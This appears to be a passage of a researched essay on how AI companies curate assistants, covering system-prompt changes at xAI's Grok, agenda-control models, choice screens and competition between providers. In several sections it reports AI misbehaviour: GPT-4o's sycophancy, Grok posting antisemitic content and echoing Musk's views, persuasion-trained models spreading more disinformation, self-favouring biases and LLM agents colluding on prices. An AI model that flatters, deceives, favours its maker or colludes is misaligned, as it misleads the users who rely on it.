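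Withdrawing the model may have been good for some of these users. OpenAI had reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too agreeable, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that people opposed the model's final retirement partly because its successor seemed cold. They may have been attached to the agreeableness that people in the sycophancy experiments enjoyed even when it didn't serve them well. Neither Wu nor Lai could test this, because they studied what people posted, not how those people fared afterwards.

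### Changes to Grok's system prompt

xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, has repeatedly changed the system prompt of its assistant Grok while keeping the name. In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an xAI cofounder said an employee had made the change without approval. In May, Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change and promised to publish its system prompts, in a statement reprinted by IT-Online.

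In early July xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). It also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the second instruction, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The company later gave a different cause, a faulty update that had brought back outdated instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that one of the instructions xAI blamed had never appeared in its published prompts, so users couldn't have learned about it by reading them.

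The New York Times measured the effect of such changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under the successive prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). A version for businesses, which ran without these prompts, gave more neutral answers. A few sentences of instruction can therefore change an agent's politics in days, though not always in the direction its owner wants.

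A new model can also change an agent's politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 percent of its early answers, while Grok 4.3 took one with 34 percent of strongly liberal users at the first question. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended the change. xAI no longer offers Grok 3, so nobody can repeat the test on it.

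As of September 2026, xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI on the code-sharing site GitHub, had not updated its published Grok prompts since 18 November 2025. Either the prompts had stayed the same for ten months or the company had stopped publishing the changes. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI company still publishing the system prompts of its chat products. Even Anthropic's published versions left out the descriptions of the model's tools, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

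### Agenda control

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents a simple model of the power to decide what others may choose from. An official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a school budget, and residents can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level, which may be last year's budget or nothing at all. Residents may therefore accept a larger budget than most of them want because the fallback is worse.

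The same reasoning can show what a curator might do. In this invented example, a scale from 0 to 1 measures how much an assistant does without asking. Nadia's ideal is 0.4. The company's ideal is 1.0, perhaps because it earns money from every task the assistant completes. The default is 0.1, and the company offers her one alternative.

The default is 0.3 away from her ideal, so she accepts anything that is no further away than that, which means anything up to 0.7. The company therefore offers 0.7. If the default were 0.3 instead, it would be only 0.1 from her ideal, and she would accept nothing above 0.5. For any default *d* below 0.4, the limit is 0.4 + (0.4 − *d*), or 0.8 − *d*:

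| Default | Furthest offer Nadia accepts | Distance of that offer from her ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

A worse default gives the company more power. Nadia accepts the offer freely in every row, but she gains nothing from it, because the company chooses the point where she is just willing to switch. Her acceptance of 0.7 also doesn't mean she wants an assistant that acts that independently.

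Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that most voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without asking them. The fallback is then a modest budget instead of none, so the official can no longer threaten to close the schools. A rule that guaranteed users a decent basic assistant might similarly protect them against offers they dislike, even if they never used it.

Withdrawing an agent can have the opposite effect. If the company removes an agent at 0.3 from the menu, leaving the default at 0.1, the furthest offer Nadia accepts rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Nothing suggests that OpenAI retired GPT-4o for this reason, but people who preferred it lost an alternative to compare other models with.

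The model fits AI products imperfectly. In Romer and Rosenthal's account, the law usually sets the fallback, whereas an AI company sets its own default. If Nadia had no way to leave, the company could make 1.0 the default and offer nothing else. Her real fallback, using another company's assistant or answering her own mail, limits what the company can do. That fallback gets worse as leaving gets harder.

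The company also has to know what she wants, but it offers the same menu to millions of people with different ideals, some of whom would refuse an agent at 0.7. Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges in *The Setter Model* that the model makes very restrictive assumptions about politics, and they are at least as restrictive here.

A later version, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), seems more alarming. The official makes one proposal after another, each starting from the result of the last vote, and under fairly general conditions she ends up with exactly what she wants, whatever the original fallback was. But each proposal needs only a majority, which can be a different one each time. Nobody can outvote Nadia about her own assistant, so a series of offers that she is free to refuse shouldn't take her past 0.7, though a series of changes made without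 asking her could.

### Why someone has to curate

Nadia can't test a mail agent for fraud before she gives it access to her mail. She would soon notice if it didn't start, as many tools in open registries don't, but not if it worked and also copied her emails. A curator can test each agent once for everyone, and most people would be worse off with a menu that had no curator.

Companies also find faults after release. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after its release, because automated monitoring had found more content that might break the company's rules. OpenAI also reversed the overly agreeable GPT-4o update four days after announcing improvements to that model. A law requiring a month's notice before every change would have kept users on both versions for another month.

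The law also gives companies reasons to curate. A company may have to keep an agent out of a country until the agent complies with that country's rules, and may have to treat children differently from adults. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its rules, and it has introduced a system that estimates whether a user is under 18.

These reasons justify some of the curator's powers much better than others. Safety can require a company to exclude an agent or withdraw one overnight, but it seldom requires the company to change an agent's political instructions without telling anyone, or to keep the same label on a setting that now does something different. Secrecy has some justification when publishing a rule would help people get around it, but that applies to only a small part of a system prompt.

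### The provider's hold over people who write their own goals

Nadia might hope to avoid all this by writing her own instructions, but the company decides how much weight they carry. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a system prompt that xAI wrote for Grok 4. If a user asks a subjective political question and demands a certain format or a partisan answer, the prompt lets Grok ignore that demand. This may stop people from tricking Grok into an embarrassing one-word answer, but a user who sincerely wants a one-word answer may not get it, and she would have to read the system prompt to find out why.

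The company's influence can also be accidental. When people asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to match its answer to theirs. According to Willison, xAI acknowledged this and changed the prompt. A user who asked for an independent opinion could have received Musk's instead, though the company apparently hadn't intended that.

Withdrawals also affect people who write their own goals. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it moved custom GPTs that used the retired models to their closest newer equivalents, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Their instructions stayed the same, but a new model may fill the gaps in them differently. Someone who had spent weeks adjusting her wording to GPT-4o would have to test it again.

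The company also learns more from written instructions than from a choice of preset. It can infer from Nadia's choice of Candid that she probably dislikes flattery. Her instructions, which must pass through the company's computers for the agent to follow them, include her budget, her free days and her caution around her boss. Using this knowledge to design presets, as OpenAI says it does, is harmless. But in the agenda model, a company that knows exactly what a user wants can make an offer that leaves her nothing to gain, while a company that has to guess must usually offer something better to be sure she accepts.

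A user who writes her own goals can copy them into another company's assistant in a minute, which gives her a clear advantage over someone who picks a preset. The new assistant won't behave identically, but she doesn't have to start again. She therefore has a better alternative if she leaves, which limits what the company can get her to accept.

### Choice screens

A choice screen makes users pick from a list, so the company no longer chooses the default for them. The EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple and Google to show one for web browsers on phones since March 2024. Akesson, Amlani and colleagues estimate in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* that, from 15 months after it took effect, the rule had raised use of Firefox by 113 percent on Apple's devices and 12 percent on Android.

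An increase of 113 percent can still be small. If one in a hundred people used Firefox on an iPhone before, about two would now. Daring Fireball's *Firefox Users on iOS Have Doubled in France and Germany* (2025) made this objection to an earlier claim of the same kind. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and has an interest in the rule, counts six million choice-screen selections in *Six Million Selections Later*, but people may select a browser and then stop using it.

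ITdaily's *Firefox gains millions of users thanks to European DMA regulations* attributes the difference between the two systems mainly to timing. Android users mostly see the browser choice screen when they set up or reset a phone. Apple users see it when they first open Safari, Apple's browser, so people who already owned iPhones saw it too. A choice screen for assistants that appeared only on new phones would miss everyone who kept an old one.

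The measured effect is weaker for search engines, since hardly any Google users moved to Bing when they had to choose. Allcott and colleagues conclude from their experiment that successful remedies expose people to the alternatives. In ProMarket, they also attribute Google's position partly to its higher quality, which no choice screen would change. *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that competition lawyers simply assumed Microsoft's 2010 browser choice screen had worked, and that people have misread a study of the later Android screen as proof that such screens can greatly reduce a dominant company's share.

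Someone also has to decide what goes on the screen. In November 2025, iPhone users in Austria saw twelve browsers in an order randomized for each user, according to Apple's *About the browser choice screen in the EU*. Random order removes the advantage of being first. But a list of twelve assistants would show Nadia mostly company names, and she couldn't tell from those which assistants ask before writing to her boss. The company she picked could also change its assistant a month later.

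### Admission rules and notice

Published admission rules would limit a curator's power to exclude agents for its own benefit. They could set out what an agent must do to get in, require the curator to give reasons when it refuses one, and let the agent's maker appeal. Requiring agents to connect properly and have an identifiable owner would exclude many broken and fraudulent entries without letting the curator reject an agent just because it is a rival. Vaguer standards, such as quality or safety, leave the curator more discretion, but it probably needs them because dishonest developers would design their agents to pass a fixed checklist.

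Notice gives people time to find a replacement. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice for GPT-4o, 30 days for GPT-4.5, three months for GPT-5 and 90 days for o3. Longer notice costs the company more, since it has to keep running a model that few people use. Two weeks may be enough to replace an agent that only chats, but Nadia would need longer to replace one that handles her mail, because she would want to check the new agent's decisions against her own before relying on it.

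Rules about withdrawal wouldn't cover silent changes, which may affect more people. A company could publish an agent's system prompt whenever it changes the agent, along with results from a fixed set of test questions before and after. The test results are needed because retraining can change an agent without changing its prompt. The company could also let researchers use retired versions to check how the agent has changed.

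AI companies that sign the safety part of the EU's Code of Practice agree to report to the EU's AI Office how they intend a model to behave, including its principles, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and its system prompt. Users don't necessarily see any of this. The regulator could notice that a company had told its assistant to favour the company's owner, but Nadia would still depend on the regulator to act.

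Any rule requiring advance notice of changes needs an exception for urgent safety fixes. A company could make such a fix at once and explain it within a few days. Having to explain each one would discourage the company from calling every change urgent.

### Portable settings and agents on the user's side

If Nadia could take her settings with her, she could switch to another company's model more easily. EU data protection law already gives people the right to get their personal data in a form that other software can read, and since September 2025 the newer Data Act has extended similar rights to data from connected devices. Her custom instructions are easy to move because they are plain text. A preset like Candid is harder to move because its name alone wouldn't make another company's model behave the same way. OpenAI could export the description behind the preset, but not the training.

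Portability also can't help people who identify their agent with a particular model. One #keep4o user who had named their assistant Rui wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Lai suggests that such people protested instead of leaving because they believed they couldn't take their assistants elsewhere.

A more ambitious remedy is an agent that works for the user across many companies' services. In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that only the user can bring together the data that Amazon, Google and others each hold about her. Companies have little reason to share such data, and the Digital Markets Act restricts the largest ones from combining it without consent. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million under that rule in April 2025.

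In a test of the idea, fifteen people downloaded their own records and gave them to an agent on their own computers. The agent had to pick out what each person would buy on Amazon in the next three months from a list that also contained 40 other products. With only the Amazon records, its top five picks included at least one real purchase 86.6 percent of the time. With the person's Google and YouTube history as well, this rose to 90.0 percent.

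This is a small gain from a lot of very private information. The comparison was also only between two versions of the same agent. It did not include Amazon's own recommendations, which can draw on the purchases of millions of other customers.

The participants in this test had more control over their records, but their agents still ran on Anthropic's models, which Anthropic could have changed or retired at any time. To avoid that, a user needs a model she can keep. In August 2025, OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that anyone can download, modify and run on their own equipment. OpenAI can't withdraw a copy that Nadia has downloaded, change its system prompt or read what she writes to it.

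But these models are more than a year old and handle only text, and the larger one needs far more computing power than an ordinary laptop has. Nobody would monitor the agent for faults or correct it overnight if it began to flatter her or mishandle her mail. She could pay a small firm to run and maintain it, but that firm would then be her curator.

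## Whether competition between providers protects the user

A user might not need a trustworthy provider if several providers compete for her. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, revised in February 2026, Collina, Goel, Roth, Ryu and Shi prove that competing AI providers can serve a user about as well as a perfectly aligned provider would, even if none shares her aims. The result holds only if their aims differ from hers in different directions.

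Their main example is a doctor who uses an AI to choose treatments. Drug makers build or sponsor the AIs, so each AI favours good treatments but also favours its own maker's drug. In this version, with invented numbers, each AI adds 0.2 to the value of its maker's drug:

| | Value to the patient | Value to maker A's AI | Value to maker B's AI | Average of the two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
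| Drug B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Maker B's AI ranks the drugs in the wrong order, and maker A's exaggerates the difference between them. Yet for each drug, the average of the two AIs' values is the patient's own value plus 0.1. Adding the same amount to both drugs' values doesn't change which is higher, so the average ranks the drugs correctly.

The general condition is that there are weights w₁, …, w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

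|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and every situation y. Here U_i is the value to provider i, u is the value to the user, and ε is the largest error. In other words, the user's values lie within ε of the providers' convex hull, apart from the constant. In the drug example both weights are ½, c is −0.1 and ε is zero. Nobody has to know the weights or calculate the average for the results to hold.

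### Testing every AI and keeping one

One of the three results closely resembles picking from a menu. Each provider first fixes how its AI will behave. The user then works out how much each AI would benefit her on average and uses the best one for every decision. Her decisions affect all the providers, including those she rejected, just as a drug maker loses sales when a doctor follows a rival's AI.

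Suppose the values in the table apply to half of the doctor's patients, and that for the other half drug B is worth 0.6 and drug A 0.5. The AIs can tell from test results which patient is which, but the doctor can't. Each maker still adds 0.2 for its own drug. The averages over all patients are then:

| What the doctor's AI recommends | Value to patients | Value to maker A | Value to maker B |
|---|---|---|---|
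| Always drug A | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Always drug B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| The better drug for each patient | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If maker A had no rival, its AI would always recommend drug A. Suppose maker B enters with an AI that always recommends drug B. The two AIs are equally good for patients, so the doctor has no reason to switch, and maker B gets 0.55. If maker B makes its AI honest, the doctor switches to it and maker B gets 0.70. Maker B could instead make its AI only slightly better than maker A's, but then maker A could win the doctor back with an honest AI. Once both AIs are honest, neither maker can gain by changing its own.

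The proof generalises this argument. In every row of the table, the makers' average value is 0.1 higher than the patients' value. So whenever patients get less than an honest AI would give them, the makers' average is also lower, and at least one maker must be worse off than with an honest AI. That maker would gain by offering an honest AI, which the doctor would choose. When the condition holds only approximately, the error can count twice, once for the current outcome and once for the honest alternative, so the user is guaranteed to come within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI would give her.

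This guarantee applies only in equilibrium, which means that no provider could do better by changing its AI while the others kept theirs the same. To reach equilibrium, companies have to predict how users will respond to an AI that hasn't been released yet and find the best response to every rival. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games. A market where companies are still experimenting may be far from equilibrium.

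### Consulting every AI

In the other two results, the user talks to all the AIs before each decision. If a perfectly aligned AI could teach her which action is best, she again comes within 2ε of that outcome in every equilibrium. The reasoning is similar, but it requires her decision to depend only on what she learns, not on which AI tells her.

The remaining result allows for a user who makes mistakes. She honestly reports her beliefs and tends to choose better options. For example, she might choose a drug worth 0.6 over one worth 0.5 only 73 percent of the time. She needs to learn only roughly how good each option is. The result assumes that her information and the AI's overlap, so that having one makes the other less useful.

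Its assumptions about people are more realistic, but its guarantee is much less practical. With two options, the formulas require nearly eight quadrillion rounds of conversation to estimate each option's value within 0.05, on a 0-to-1 scale, with 95 percent probability. Real conversations probably need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show that.

Consulting several AIs isn't enough to protect the user if their makers ignore one another. The paper illustrates this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge wants to convict them and acquit the rest. A prosecutor who thinks nobody else is advising the judge reveals nothing, because the judge will then convict everyone. A defence lawyer who thinks the same calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. The judge decides correctly in two thirds of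 cases, no better than if she had convicted everyone without listening.

A user who asks three chatbots the same question is protected only if each chatbot's maker has taken the other two into account. Similarly, a prosecutor who knew about the defence lawyer would gain by revealing the truth, because otherwise half of the guilty would go free.

### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of AIs can match a person's values better than any single AI. To represent the user, they told a model to judge 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset as an ordinary person would. To represent the AIs, they gave the same model 100 rewordings of that instruction. The best combination had a 52 percent lower mean squared error than the best single AI, so its typical error was about 31 percent lower.

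For films in the MovieLens dataset, the user's values were real viewers' average ratings. The best combination reduced the squared error by about 75 percent, or 71 percent if the weights had to add up to 1. A simple average of all the AIs did worse than the best single AI. The best combinations gave weight to about 18 of the 100 AIs for ethics and 26 for films.

These tests favour the theory, because rewording one instruction a hundred times produces small, varied errors around the same target. The researchers got similar results with more distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a fan of action films. A better test used OpinionQA, which contains answers to American opinion surveys from real people and nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen people from each of four surveys, the best combination of models consistently matched a person's answers better than the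 best single model, and adding models generally helped.

All three tests measure average error, while the theorems limit the largest error for any action in any situation. A combination could fit a person's views well on most questions and still be badly wrong on the question they care about most. The tests also assume that a model's answers reflect its provider's aims, though the two may be quite different.

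The researchers then simulated the selection game with up to six providers. The user's result sometimes equalled the guaranteed minimum but never fell below it. In most cases, adding a second provider improved her result significantly.

One of their invented examples shows how this can happen. In each of three situations, one action is worth 0.92 to the user and a safe compromise is worth 0.78. A provider without rivals recommends the best action only in the situation where it profits from it, and the compromise in the other two, so the user gets 0.83 on average. When two more providers enter, each profiting from the best action in a different situation, they can win the user only by recommending the best action in more situations. The providers keep outdoing each other until she gets 0.92 every time.

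### Many users with different values

The original theorems assume that all users want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, by four of the same researchers, extends them to users who want different things. If providers can give each user a different AI, competition can protect every user separately under a similar condition. If everyone gets the same AI, competition may fail completely.

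In one of the paper's examples, a single provider serves one user, whose payoff is 1 for a correct decision and 2/3 for not deciding. The provider also benefits when she decides correctly, so it tells her everything it knows. Then a second user arrives with the same preferences, but the provider strongly prefers that this one not decide. Because it can't inform one user without informing the other, it tells them both nothing, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3. In another example, two competing providers each want to keep a different user uninformed, and both withhold everything.

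A possible disadvantage of prebuilt agents is that a preset is the same for everyone who picks it, whereas an agent that adapts to a user's written instructions or memories is closer to the personalised case. A prebuilt agent can recover much of the benefit of personalisation by first asking the user about herself and adapting to her answers. The paper proves that this works if each provider's aims are roughly a weighted sum of its users' aims and one extra round of conversation adds little burden.

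Some groups are also harder to serve than others. When the researchers fitted combinations of models to different groups' answers in OpinionQA, people who described themselves as very conservative were consistently the hardest political group to match. The error for the hardest groups was 5 to 20 percent above average.

### Whether providers keep their behaviour fixed

The doctor's evaluation is useful only if the AI stays the same afterwards. Suppose she chooses maker B's honest AI, and maker B then quietly changes it to recommend drug B every time. Maker B's value rises from 0.70 to 0.75 and the patients' falls from 0.60 to 0.55. Collina and colleagues justify assuming that the AI stays the same by the cost of training one, but a company can change a system prompt in minutes, as xAI did with Grok. They accept that their theoretical model may fit less well as agents change more over time.

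A user can partly make up for this by repeating her tests and switching when the results get worse. Her threat to leave then has to substitute for the commitment in the theorem, and that threat is weaker if she tests only once a year or would lose months of saved memories by switching.

Providers also have to be able to build the honest AI. In the original paper, all the AIs have the same information. When their information differs, the later paper guarantees only what a perfectly aligned AI could achieve with the information they all share. If one company's model is much better than the rest, its rivals can force it to be about as useful as an honest version of their own models, but not necessarily to use its full ability to help the user.

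### Whether users can tell which AI is better

The proof also assumes that the user will choose the honest AI. Participants in Ellis and Huang's experiment did little better than chance at picking the agent that suited them, which is a serious problem for this assumption.

Competition can still protect the doctor when she misjudges the AIs. If she overrates every AI by 0.1, she still picks the best one. If a pleasant manner makes an AI seem 0.06 better, an honest provider can copy the manner. Competition fails to protect her when the quality that attracts her conflicts with honesty, for example when confident claims about one drug make an AI worth 0.55 look better than an honest one worth 0.60.

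El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found signs of such a conflict. They trained two small models to win over simulated audiences in sales, election campaigns and social media. They told the models to stay truthful, but most kinds of harmful behaviour they measured still increased. For example, training raised the share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, although the other model's share fell.

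Real people also preferred one trained model's product descriptions to those of the untrained version in 56 percent of 925 comparisons. The share of misleading descriptions rose only from 2.3 to 2.6 percent with training, so most of the trained model's extra appeal must have come from something other than misleading claims.

The audiences in these experiments judged messages without living with the results. Nadia would eventually notice that an agent had booked bad restaurants, and a company that relied on misleading her would then lose her as a customer. Competition should therefore protect users best when they see the consequences soon and can connect them to the agent. It should protect them less when an agent advises them about a quarrel, because they may never trace the effects to that advice.

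### Whether there are enough rivals, and whether they collude

The number of providers a user needs depends on why the providers are biased. In the drug example, two are enough because their biases cancel exactly. But all the relevant drug makers have to take part, and the doctor would lose this protection if maker B withdrew.

The paper also considers companies that all try to match the user's values and miss at random. If their errors are independent, a simple average of enough companies will be close to her values. With two actions and two situations, the formula requires 254 companies to keep the largest error within 0.1 with 95 percent probability. Even then, the guarantee allows a loss of 0.2, more than is at stake in the drug example. The formula is conservative, and the simulations suggest that a few companies can do much better. Still, a user shouldn't count on random errors cancelling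 out among the handful of leading companies.

In the drug example, the two makers have nothing to gain from colluding to be dishonest, because together they get 1.40 when the doctor uses an honest AI and 1.30 when she uses a biased one. More generally, if the condition holds exactly, no agreement to mislead the user can benefit every provider whose aims count in the average.

Companies share some interests, such as higher prices, even though each could gain by undercutting the others. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents in simulated markets learned to keep prices stable together without explicit agreement. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) cites research in which agents colluded across differently worded prompts, but notes that coordination may be harder in real markets because companies use different models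 and information. This research covers agents that set prices, and nobody has shown that AI companies coordinate on how candid their assistants are.

### Biases that every provider shares

Suppose a patient would do best without any drug, which is worth 0.65 to her, while drug A is worth 0.6 and drug B 0.5. Both makers lose when patients go without, so both AIs value that option at only 0.45:

| | Value to the patient | Value to maker A's AI | Value to maker B's AI |
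|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Drug B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| No drug | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Every weighted average of the two AIs' values gives no drug a value of 0.45 and drug A a value of at least 0.60, so no choice of weights can correct this. Subtracting a constant doesn't help either, since it lowers the values of all three options equally. Both AIs can recommend drug A in equilibrium because even maker B prefers the patient taking its rival's drug to taking none. Adding a third maker with the same interest wouldn't help, but adding an insurer that wanted to avoid unnecessary prescriptions might.

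Some biases of real models point in different directions. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred whichever company researchers said had made them. In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers asked models how likely an AI bubble was to burst within five years. Three Claude models gave a lower probability when the question mentioned investing in Anthropic than when it mentioned other AI companies. Two GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and a Gemini model was slightly more pessimistic when the investment was in Google. A user could avoid much of this bias by comparing these assistants.

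Flattery is different, because all the models seem to be biased in the same direction. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model raised more points in favour of the user's initial leaning than against it. The amount varied, so switching models could reduce the bias, but averaging their answers would not remove it. The researchers also found no significant trend since 2024, so competition doesn't appear to be making models more or less sycophantic.

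Models also make many of the same factual errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Suppose k models have equally large errors that average out to zero over many questions, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the models' average answer, as a share of one model's error, is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). Averaging three models with independent errors would reduce the error by 42 percent. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models would reduce it by only 8 percent, and even an unlimited number would reduce it by only 12 percent. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more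 accurate models had more similar errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

Models' opinions show a weaker version of the same pattern. According to *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), most pairs of models leaned the same way across opinion questions, and models from the same family were especially similar.

Current models express a much narrower range of values than their users do, so many users' values probably lie outside the convex hull of the models' values. This doesn't harm users whose values are inside it, but someone who cares far more about autonomy than any provider does gets a weaker guarantee, and adding similar providers won't improve it. However, the theorem concerns what companies want, which studies of their models' answers don't measure directly. Models could also be similar because their makers are competing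 for the same typical customer.

The presets within one product don't compete with each other the way providers do. A bias that serves OpenAI could be present in every ChatGPT personality, so Nadia gets more protection from comparing two companies' assistants than from trying all seven presets.

Writing an instruction can sometimes remove a bias that every agent on the menu has. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that had a reason to recommend sponsored products. A user instruction of about thirty tokens (some twenty words) eliminated the effect of sponsorship in all twelve. But the user has to suspect the bias before she can write such an instruction. The paper also makes an exception for harmful sponsored products, a problem it doesn't expect user education or comparison sites to solve.

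## Presets that the user can edit

One short instruction stopped ready-made models from favouring sponsored products, and Nadia can adjust a preset in the same way. She can pick Candid, use it for a week and then change what she dislikes. This is less work than writing her own goals from scratch, and the edited preset may suit her better than the original.

### ChatGPT's adjustable characteristics

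On 19 December 2025, OpenAI added four controls to ChatGPT's personality menu, for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Some users were already complaining about the tone of the new GPT-5.2 models, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Each control can be set to More, Default or Less. The reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* would have preferred sliders.

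OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* still shows the same four controls. With three settings each and seven base styles, they allow 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations. Choosing one takes five decisions and no writing, and conveys about nine bits of information, compared with fewer than three for the preset alone. But all the combinations concern manner, and none would make an agent decline a Sunday invitation.

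The controls may affect content a little. In OpenAI's sample replies to someone who wants job interview tips, the reply with more warmth gives three tips, while the one with less warmth gives five, including researching the company and confirming the logistics. OpenAI says the Less setting keeps replies equally long and complete, but doesn't say this about More. Real replies may not follow the pattern in these samples.

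ChatGPT now has other controls besides these four. In August 2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for how much thought ChatGPT puts into a reply. Since May, ChatGPT can also show which saved memories, past chats and custom instructions shaped a reply, though the list may be incomplete. If Candid starts to flatter Nadia, she can check whether an old memory is the cause and delete it.

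### Starting from something complete

Editing presets can work better than offering a longer menu. On the single scale used earlier, three presets at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 leave users an average of 0.083 from their ideal. If More and Less each move a preset by 1/9, the three presets cover nine evenly spaced positions, and the average distance falls to about 0.028.

A user reaches one of those nine positions by considering three presets and three settings, or six options in total. If considering each option adds 0.01 to her loss, as in the earlier example, her total loss is 0.088. Nine separate presets would fit her equally well, but her total loss would be 0.118. The best ordinary menu, which has five presets, gives 0.100. The advantage of adjustable settings grows with the number of traits. With three positions on each of five scales, covering every combination would take 243 separate agents,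 but five controls would need only fifteen positions in total.

Researchers have studied this kind of choice among shoppers. *Variety for Sale* (1998), by Cynthia Huffman and Barbara Kahn, compared showing shoppers a product's many versions as complete alternatives with taking them through the product one attribute at a time. Going by attribute made the range seem less complex and left shoppers more satisfied with the process, particularly when they had to state a preference for each attribute.

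In *Product Customization via Starting Solutions* (2014), Christian Hildebrand, Gerald Häubl and Andreas Herrmann had some people build a product attribute by attribute, while others picked one of a few complete products and altered it. Those who started from a complete product found the task less complex and were more satisfied with the result. This is compatible with the earlier finding, though it seems to be the opposite, because looking through a long list of finished products is much harder than choosing from a few and adjusting one.

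People who started from a complete product also chose more features and so spent more. That benefits the seller, but it's less clear that it benefits the buyer. An AI company could likewise offer presets that connect more apps, or give the agent more independence, than most users would have chosen from scratch.

These results apply only partly to agents. A shopper can see a sofa's fabric and knows that changing it won't affect the legs, but Nadia can't tell what "more warmth" means until she has tried it, and changing one trait of a language model can change others. Someone choosing an agent therefore has even more reason to start with a complete one, which she can try before deciding what to change, and to test it again after each change.

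ChatGPT already lets users edit presets for some tasks that run on their own. Since August 2026, OpenAI has let users share scheduled tasks, and recipients can edit the instructions before running an independent copy. Nadia could take a friend's task for summarising new invitations and add her rule about Sundays. Because the copy is independent, her friend's later edits won't change it.

### Sliders, comparisons and background learning

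Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, compared three ways of adjusting an assistant with simply typing what you want. They steered a small model's activations towards or away from a trait such as luxury, at a strength from −100 to 100. The designs differed in how they set that strength:

- In SELECT, the user moves a slider whenever she likes.
- In CALIBRATE, she compares pairs of replies before the conversation starts and says which she prefers.
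- In LEARN, the system works it out from her messages, so a complaint about prices moves it towards cheaper suggestions.

Fourteen people in the United States and Canada rated their own taste on a scale of 1 to 10, for example from budget to luxury. They then used all three designs, and a plain chatbot that they could only prompt, in random order. They did a different task with each one, choosing gifts, holidays, restaurants or recipes. The researchers estimated where each reply fell on the same scale by comparing its text with Yelp reviews of places at either end.

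| Design | Correlation between replies and the user's own rating | People who rated it most likely to use again |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 0.11 | 0 |
| SELECT | 0.46 | 6 |
| CALIBRATE | 0.59 | 3 |
| LEARN | 0.26 | 5 |

The correlations for prompting alone and for LEARN were not statistically significant. But the study had only fourteen people, and only three or four of them used each design for a given task. The analysis also treats several replies from the same conversation as separate data points, which makes the correlations look more certain than they are. With one data point per person, even SELECT's correlation of 0.46 would not be statistically significant.

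The comparison also favoured the adjustable designs. Bo and colleagues call their baseline relatively weak, because participants got no template or other help with their prompts. The model had only nine billion parameters, so a current assistant would probably respond better to the same prompts. Each task also depended on a single trait that the researchers had already identified, so participants did not have to work out what mattered to them.

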